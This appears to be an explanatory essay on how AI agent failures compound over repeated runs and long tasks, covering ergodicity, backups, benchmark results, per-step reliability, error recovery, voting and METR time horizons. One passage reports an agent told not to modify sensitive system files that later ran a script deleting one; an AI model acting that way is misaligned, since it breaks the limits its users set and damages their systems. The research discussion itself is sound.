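For the first six runs, the median user does better than the mean, because more than half of users have not yet had a failure. At the seventh run, the median drops from 1.77 to 0.53. A company that tried this agent for six runs would probably see only gains, and would learn little about how it would perform over fifty.

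After 50 runs, the 11% of users with two failures or fewer hold 82% of the total value, and only they have reached the mean. *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* (2020) makes the corresponding point about national income, that inequality is rising if income per head grows faster than the typical individual's income. A firm that owned all the stakes would receive the mean and might reasonably be pleased with the agent, but most individual owners would not be.

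The long-run result changes if gains and losses are fixed amounts that do not scale with the stake. Suppose a user starts with $1,000 and each run gains her $100 or loses her $700, with the same probabilities as before. The first run is identical to that of the multiplying version. After 50 runs, the mean and median are both $2,000, provided that she can cover any temporary deficit. With multiplying factors, the median user has $177.

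The mean stake can grow while the median shrinks, even with an agent that usually succeeds. With these two factors, the mean grows if the success rate is above 87.5%, but the typical user's stake grows only if it is above 92.7%. A 90% success rate falls between the two thresholds. It would be enough for the typical user's stake to grow if failures left her with at least 42% of her stake instead of 30%.

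### Backups and resets

Now suppose the user keeps backups that the agent cannot reach, so that a failed run costs her some time and a little recent work. Failure multiplies her stake by 0.97 instead of 0.3. The expected factor becomes 0.99 + 0.097 = 1.087, and the growth rate over time becomes

0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.1 ln 0.97 ≈ 0.083,

or a factor of 1.086. The mean grows by 8.7% per run and the typical user's stake by 8.6%. After 50 runs the mean is about 65 times the starting stake and the median about 63 times. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs with or without backups, so its benchmark average cannot reveal which of the two situations a user is in.

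Backups bring the two growth rates closer by removing most of the fluctuation, even if some restorations fail. If one restoration in ten fails and leaves the user with 30% of her stake, the mean stake still grows by 8.0% per run and the typical stake by 7.4%.

Benchmarks usually give the agent a fresh copy of the environment for every run, so nothing carries over and the tasks are independent. This makes scores comparable, but it also removes the carryover that could harm an individual user.

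A team might sometimes abandon a tangled codebase and start again from a clean version. The effect of such resets depends on how often they happen. *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events* analyses a quantity that returns to its starting value with probability q at each turn and is otherwise multiplied by a random factor. Its mean settles only if the expected factor times (1 − q) is below 1. If the expected factor is 1.02, resets must happen in more than about 2% of runs. If they happen in 5%, the mean settles at about 1.6 times the starting value.

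The averages can differ even when the distribution is stable. In *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting*, Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues (2021) studied random resets in the continuous version of the coin gamble. The distribution stopped changing over time, but the process remained non-ergodic. The average of a sample reliably behaved as it would in an ergodic process only when the resetting was strong enough.

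### Stakes in simulated businesses, documents and code

Some benchmarks let gains and losses carry over, usually in a simulated business that starts each day with the capital left from the day before. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models run a shop that trades with other businesses. The models' mean final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. Of all runs, 51% lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in every trial. In *YC-Bench* (2026), which simulates a startup, 3 of 12 models increased their capital.

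*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. Customers' demand and suppliers' pricing follow fixed rules, so the differences between one model's runs come almost entirely from its own choices. The benchmark ranks models by mean final assets over five runs, including bankrupt runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with ¥1,431,425, about 14 times its starting money. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

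Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a similar score, the money left after a year of running a vending machine, averaged over five runs. Both scores estimate an ensemble average, and five runs may be too few for a stake that multiplies. In the example with factors of 1.1 and 0.3, 55% of groups of five users have no member who reaches the expected value after 50 runs, so the group's average also falls short. A mean over five runs may therefore miss the expected value and also fail to describe the typical user.

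It is uncertain how far this applies to the simulated shops, since their growth is only partly multiplicative. A shop with more capital can buy more stock, but in *Business Arena* it also pays a fixed daily overhead, which is an additive loss. The published means and bankruptcy counts are not enough to calculate a growth rate over time.

Damage can also build up in a document that a model edits repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for edits in reversible pairs. One pair split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merged them back together. A perfect editor would return the original, so the researchers could score how much of it survived. Each edit was a separate session in which the model received the current documents, so the test measured damage carried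 between runs.

After 20 edits, the three best models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average score of 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus (73.1%) and GPT 5.4 (71.5%). Newer models have since replaced them. Scores after a few edits did not reliably predict scores after many. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT 5 fell to 48.3% by the end and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

The averages declined smoothly, but single documents often did not. Sudden drops of ten points or more accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, and 55% of its sequences had at least one such drop. A user would therefore probably see either a modest decline or a serious loss.

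The inequality between powers and averages may also apply here. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first pair of edits. If it had lost the same proportion in all ten pairs, 56% would have remained, but 71.5% did. Documents differ in how easily models damage them. 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Documents that are hard to damage keep the average up after others have deteriorated. No one in the experiment checked the edits or restored an older copy, so the results apply to users who do neither.

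*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a program and then extend it through three to eight stages. Each stage began with a new session, and only the agent's own code carried over. GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models, met all the new requirements at 28.1% of stages, but all the new and old requirements at only 14.8%. Across all models, the average cost of a stage rose 2.2 times from start to finish. In 77% of the sequences, the code's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated.

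Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version, but quality then declined just as fast as without them. Orlanski and colleagues' results show that damage to a codebase persists and makes later work more expensive, but not that each failure removes a fixed proportion of the codebase's value, as it does in the example with factors of 1.1 and 0.3.

### Which real uses carry a stake

The mean outcome and the typical user's outcome differ as they do in that example only if damage persists and grows with the size of the stake. Baumann and colleagues list a principled measure of non-ergodicity among the field's open problems. Until one exists, a user has to judge whether the average applies to them by the damage that remains after a failed run.

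| Use of an agent | What a failed run leaves behind | Gap between mean and typical user |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, each in a new session | Nothing | None |
| Bookings with a fixed cancellation fee | A bounded loss that adds up | None in the average loss per booking |
| Code with version control, tests and backups | Some lost time | Small |
| A codebase that nobody reviews | Faults that slow later work | Probable, but of unknown size |
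| A trading account that reinvests its profits | A loss in proportion to the balance | Potentially large |
| A database without backups | Possibly nothing at all | Large, because one failure can be final |

The last row combines a stake with a survival curve. Suppose the stake is a user's data, and each run adds 10% to its value with probability 0.99 and otherwise destroys it. After 100 runs, 63% of users have nothing, although the mean stake is about 5,000 times its starting value. The growth rate over time is again minus infinity, so the useful figure is the share of users whose data survives.

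Most current use seems closer to the top of the table. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of nearly a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where developers can easily undo many mistakes.

Anthropic's model Claude made these judgements one action at a time, so they provide little information about damage that builds up over a sequence. Even a small share of irreversible actions can also matter in a long run. If these actions were spread evenly, 55% of runs with 100 actions would include at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, and many of them are what the user wanted.

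### Stopping, diversifying and insuring

A natural objection is that a user doesn't have to entrust everything to the agent 50 times whatever happens, as the user in the example does. She could stop when things go wrong, entrust only part of her stake to it, or share the risk with others.

Stopping after a failure helps less than one might hope, because the loss has already occurred. If every user in the example quits at her first failure, the median final stake rises from 0.18 to 0.53, but still only about a quarter of users finish ahead. Interrupting a run before it does damage is much more effective. If the user catches half of the failures in time and they leave her stake unchanged, the growth rate over time becomes

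0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.3 ≈ +0.026.

The typical stake now grows by 2.6% per run, and catching just 29% of failures would be enough to stop the decline.

Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent interrupted about 5% of its turns and experienced users about 9%. But experienced users also let the agent work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. People were less involved in harder tasks, taking part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Users can only stop damage they notice. Laban and colleagues describe the errors in their documents as silent, and a reader who never compares an edited ledger with the original may not find them.

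Exposing part of the stake works if the user can divide it. For a gamble that multiplies the exposed part by w with probability p and by l otherwise, the Kelly share, as Verbruggen and colleagues derive it, is

f* = [p(w − l) + l − 1] / [(w − 1)(1 − l)].

With w = 1.1, l = 0.3 and p = 0.9, f* is about 29%. A user who resets her exposed share to that level before every run can expect her total stake to grow by 0.3% per run over time. If she exposes more than about 53%, it shrinks. An account balance is easy to divide this way, but an agent that maintains a codebase may need access to most of it. Permissions can still limit what the agent can delete.

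Sharing the risk is more powerful. Suppose two users with equal stakes add up their results after every run and split the total. When one succeeds and the other fails, both end up with a factor of 0.7. Their growth rate over time is

0.81 ln 1.1 + 0.18 ln 0.7 + 0.01 ln 0.3 ≈ +0.001,

so even a pool of two turns a decline of 3.4% per run into slight growth. A pool of ten grows by 1.7%, close to the 2% of the expected value. Insurance achieves something similar. A failure costs 80% of the stake compared with a success, so full cover costs the insurer an average of 8% of the stake per run. At any premium between 8% and 10%, the insurer makes a profit on average and the user's stake grows with certainty.

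These calculations assume that failures strike users independently. But users of the same agent share a model, and a flaw in an update could harm all of them at once. Suppose everyone fails together in 5% of runs, and separate failures bring each user's total failure rate to the same 10% as before. Then even an unlimited pool shrinks by 0.7% per run, because nobody can compensate the others when everyone loses at once. An insurer would therefore need to know how often failures coincide, which a benchmark average doesn't measure.

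## Controlled experiments on errors at each step

Several researchers have tested the product rule by giving models tasks that differ mainly in their number of steps. Nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the results concern errors that compound within a task, not the gap between ensemble and time averages.

### How many steps a given reliability allows

If an agent finishes H steps with probability r^H, it finishes with probability s when the number of steps is

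H = ln s / ln r.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula by assuming that r stays constant throughout the run and that the agent never corrects an error.

| Per-step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, ln r is close to −(1 − r), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. Improving reliability from 99% to 99.5% per step would have this effect, but the gain would look negligible on a test of single steps. For the 50% length to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, reliability must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in reliability, so Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can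 make progress look slower than it is.

The formula also requires a very precise estimate of r. If an agent's true reliability is 0.999 per step, a tester who checks 1,000 separate steps has a 37% chance of seeing no errors. In that case, the tester would estimate that r is 1 and predict success on tasks of any length.

### A running sum and a doctored history

To test whether r stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matches common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supply the dictionary and the sequence of words, so the model needs no outside knowledge or plan.

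Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right every time. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant reliability of about 95.5% per turn would do equally badly over 15 turns, but a one-turn test of Qwen3 32B would have shown 100% accuracy.

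Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes could cause this. To separate the two, the researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy after an error-free history was still lower than at the start, so length caused part of the drop. Adding wrong answers lowered it further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the history contained more errors.

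However, self-conditioning cannot explain why whole runs failed. Sinha and colleagues count a run as a success only if it contains no mistakes, so mistakes after the first make no difference. Until the first mistake, the history is correct, so the run's reliability depends on the accuracy that the researchers measured after a correct history, which fell only because of length. Self-conditioning matters when an agent could still recover from its error, or when partly correct work has some value.

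Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning made the models less likely to continue a pattern. Alternatively, the models may have approached each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning no longer appeared in the conversation.

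Reasoning also let models do more steps within one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add two numbers in a turn. With a success rate of at least 80%, its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed about 200 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 1,000. Under the product rule, an 80% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly corresponds to about one error in 4,500 steps. These models are from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

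An agent's mistakes can also change the world outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the altered histories had no environment for the errors to change. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the mistake from its record does not restore the file, and the agent may then carry on as if nothing had happened.

Evidence from agents with tools is harder to interpret. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that agents with errors in their history succeeded less often afterwards, even with advanced commercial models, but it cautions that difficult tasks could cause both the errors and the lower success. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison that held the model and task fixed across repeated runs. After an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart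 from it too.

Copying may be part of the cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models become more likely to make a tool call just after seeing that call fail. This happened on at least 90% of test items, and 83% of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the context. Deleting the failed call doesn't solve the problem, because it returns the model to the same conversation that led to the call.

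### Nine models on tasks of 2 to 32 steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks. Three involve tracking account balances, a variable among distractions, or a text under repeated edits. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain and must call a tool to discover each link, so it cannot plan the route in advance. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three curves for how success declined as tasks got longer. The geometric curve of the product rule fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then collapsed.

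The best of three curves may still fit poorly, and the data are limited. Every published success rate on the hidden chain is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each model was probably run 15 times at each length. Two successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 38%. The last column below shows the product rule's prediction for 16 links, which is the square of each model's success rate at 8.

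| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Predicted for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The three strongest models did worse at 16 links than the product rule predicts. If the first half of a long chain is as easy as a short chain, Qwen2.5-72B's reliability per link fell from about 98% in the first half to 79% in the second, which would be a rising hazard rate. Qwen2.5-7B apparently improved between 4 and 16 links, but this may only be noise from the small samples.

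All nine models are small or old by late-2026 standards. The commercial ones are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Current agents routinely complete far longer tasks, so the lengths at which these models failed are of little use for predicting where a current agent would fail.

Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within long runs, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But this average appears to include steps taken after a run had already gone wrong, and agents rarely recovered, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. For example, if an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps and never recovers, its average accuracy is about 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten. The results on the hidden chain are better evidence of a rising hazard than this decline is.

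In the same study, Mittal projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100 from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61. But 0.61^8 is only 0.02, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. The projected figures look like averages of r^H, where r is the per-step reliability and H is the number of steps, over very different combinations of model and task. Such an average is higher than the mean reliability raised to the same power. If about a quarter of the combinations almost never failed, the average would stay near 0.24 at 100 steps even if the rest almost always failed, and 0.24 would not be a typical agent's chance of success.

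Mittal's last experiment tested whether long conversations or large numbers of steps reduce the model's success rate. In the ordinary version of the three tracking tasks, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the whole history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. When the model instead saw a shortened history and a summary of the current state, each doubling halved the odds. When all the instructions were in a single turn, the success rate was lower throughout but declined at about the same rate as in the ordinary version.

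This shows that shortening the history can backfire, but here it also removed work that the model might have used to check itself. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns helped in their task, where the model needed only the running total. The effect of trimming probably depends on whether later steps require the removed content.

### Differences between kinds of work

Steps are easy to count in synthetic tasks, but real tasks differ in more than their number of steps. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) collected 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. In the simpler of two harnesses, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and was 52.1%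 on the longest.

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. The scores below give partial credit for completed parts of a task.

| Kind of work | Under 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Part of the reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25.

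Scores on short tasks were also a poor guide to which model would do better on long ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 34.3% of the longest, while Llama 3.3 70B passed 74.7% and 54.5%. Giving agents a notepad for storing observations did not help on long runs. It lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on the resulting benchmark, HORIZON, in four settings and collected over 3,100 runs. Success on web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up through more of it. The researchers had chosen web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini passed in a preliminary run. Some of those passes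 were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the initial drop in success.

The steepest published declines come from tests on a simulated pair of robot arms. As the researchers lengthened the tasks, the success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, then 25.9%, then 7.4% for GPT-5-mini, and from 96.3% to 25.9%, then 11.1%, then 3.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Under the product rule, GPT-5-mini's first drop would require a task nearly 12 times as long. The samples were again small, since the percentages fit nine tasks with three runs each.

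The robot experiment also gave the models no chance to recover from errors. Each model wrote a complete plan of movements, and the simulator carried it out without showing the model any intermediate results. If a gripper missed a cube, the remaining movements went ahead anyway. An agent that sees the result of each action has a better chance of recovering, so these figures are probably a poor guide to how it would perform.

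### Clustered errors and rising hazards

Khanal and colleagues argue that long tasks are exponentially harder than the product rule implies because errors are positively correlated, meaning that one error makes others more likely. With the error rate per step held fixed, the effect goes the other way. For two steps that each succeed with probability r,

probability that both succeed = r² + c,

where c is the covariance between the two errors. It is positive if the errors tend to occur together, so clustering makes an error-free run more likely.

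Suppose that an agent makes errors in 1% of its steps and that a task has 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs contain none. Suppose instead that the agent makes no errors in 90% of runs and errs at 10% of steps in the rest. The overall error rate is still 1%, but 90% of runs are free of errors. The bad runs contain ten errors on average, but if the first error is fatal, the later ones make no difference. This is another case in which variation in the error rate between runs makes success more likely than the average error rate would imply.

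In their derivation, Khanal and colleagues mistakenly infer from a larger variance in the number of errors that fewer runs will have none. When the average number of errors is fixed, clustering increases the variance by concentrating errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

Khanal and colleagues' data do not show a general exponential penalty either. They treat the 5–30 minute tasks as twice as long as the shortest ones and the 30–120 minute tasks as four times as long. On that assumption, five of the ten models did clearly worse than the product rule predicts on the 5–30 minute tasks, but eight did better than it predicts on the 30–120 minute tasks. The paper illustrates its argument with Qwen3 30B, which had a predicted success rate of 33.0% on the 30–120 minute tasks and an actual rate of 22.2%. On the same tasks, however, Mistral 24B had a predicted rate of 29.5% and an actual rate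 of 62.6%.

What does make long tasks worse than the product rule predicts is a hazard rate that rises while the run is still on track. If λ_t is the hazard at step t, the general rule that Wang and colleagues give is

probability of success = (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_H).

Suppose an agent's chance of failing at each step is 1% for the first 50 steps and 3% for the next 50. It completes 60.5% of 50-step tasks, so the product rule predicts that it will complete 36.6% of 100-step tasks, but it actually completes 13.2%. Forgetting is one reason the failure rate might rise. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one, even though the instruction was still in its history.

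Khanal and colleagues found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They offer this as a different sign of correlated errors, but these runs had little time for one error to cause another, so it seems more likely that the long tasks were harder from the beginning.

### Recovery from errors

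All these calculations treat an error as final, but agents often notice mistakes and correct them. If an agent repairs a share q of its errors before they do lasting harm, its effective reliability per step is

r_effective = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q).

An agent that gets each step right with probability r = 0.99 and repairs 90% of its errors behaves like one with r = 0.999, so its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%.

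| Share of errors repaired | Effective reliability | Success on 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 19% | 0.9919 | 44% | 85 |
| 57% | 0.9957 | 65% | 161 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 90% | 693 |

The two middle rows use measured rates. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B repaired 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% if the later error was of the same type. The two studies used different tasks and different definitions of an error, so the rows are only illustrations. A 90% repair rate is an optimistic assumption for agents like these.

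An agent can repair only the errors it notices. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If an agent with r = 0.99 fixed exactly the errors it flagged, it would complete 91% of 100-step tasks when every error produced a message, and 66% when every error produced a plausible wrong value. *ASIWorld* (2026) found a similar contrast in a survival game. Most agents eventually overcame explicit errors, often after many attempts, but they overlooked details when they received no error message.

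Agents may fail to correct an error even when evidence against it is visible. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 72% of them, evidence against the original error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents repair errors in general, because the sample excludes every run in which a repair led to success.

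An agent also has to repair errors before they become irreversible. In a model by Wang and colleagues, a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing the contamination, about 60% survive, because it eventually repairs five errors in six. Self-conditioning does harm by making a contaminated run less likely to recover.

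Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing a long task into short ones to bring its success rate closer to that of short tasks, but the whole task succeeds only if every piece does. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so it would complete four independent ones in a row 74.5% of the time, less than the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks without dividing them. Dividing a task helps if someone can check each piece and repeat it when it is wrong.

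### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took division and checking to an extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive non-reasoning model, for each move and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move.

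For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability r and all wrong answers agree, the chance that the right one wins with a lead of d votes is

r^d / [r^d + (1 − r)^d].

With r = 0.99, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate from one step in 100 to one in about 970,000. A lead of four gives a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, whereas the chance without voting is effectively zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical on very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that a lead of three was enough for their model, whose error rate was well below 1%, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

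This worked because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step was tiny, and a program could tell whether two answers were identical. The system could also collect any number of votes before it moved a disk. An agent could similarly vote on drafts of an email before sending one, but it couldn't make several real purchases just to compare them.

Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. To keep errors independent, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these often came from confused reasoning. When the researchers included these answers, more moves had two wrong votes than independence would predict. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

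If a model is usually wrong about a step, voting makes a correct decision less likely. With r = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must change places. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones.

The number of steps was a poor guide to success. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of runs with 16 pieces on each side, which takes 288 moves, but in none of the runs with 15 pieces on each side, which takes 255.

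Pushkin and Abbé overcame this by having the model predict eight moves at a time and combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 then solved the 15-piece puzzle in every run. The extra context let the model correct moves it consistently got wrong in isolation. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might succeed where repeated votes by one model fail.

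## How success falls with task length in METR's data

The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, which avoids counting steps. Several researchers have used its data to study how success falls as tasks get longer, and have reached different conclusions. As in the controlled experiments, nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the data cover only errors within a task.

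### Timing tasks on people

The suite that METR used until November 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take people from a second to 30 hours and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires and times professionals who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

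Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have lengths estimated by an expert, because nobody produced a usable time. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their own job.

Task length and time horizon don't depend on how long the agent works, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work for two hours. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

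A task also has to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on the problems in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This distinction affects how errors compound. An agent that solves 90% of one-hour problems will solve about 900 of the 1,000, and those answers are useful without the others, but a debugging job that goes wrong nine-tenths of the way through may be useless.

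### From pass rates to a horizon

METR runs each agent six to eight times on every task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then check runs that show signs of cheating. For each agent, METR fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here t is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. The curve is an ordinary logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t, and statisticians call it log-logistic when plotted against t itself. In a note of March 2026, METR gives the horizon for any success rate s:

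T_s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so β is almost exactly 1. With that slope, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The model would pass about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

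### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR's task suite was almost too easy for the best agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

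On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results on a harder set of tasks, some of which take people far longer than any in the old suite. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is less precise than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes.

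The update also added work that software cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, although Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A one-week horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

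The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

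### A half-life for agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour one by doing eight hours' work twice? The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

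p(t) = (1/2)^(t / T_50),

where T_50, the 50% horizon, is the half-life. This is the product rule with human minutes in place of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.2% per minute.

Under this rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, and one that passes 90% of one-hour tasks passes 81% of two-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate s follows from the half-life:

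T_s = T_50 × ln s / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Reaching a given length with 99% reliability would therefore take about six more doublings than reaching it with 50%. Those doublings would have taken nearly four years when horizons doubled every seven months, and would take less than two years at the current rate of one every 3.6 months.

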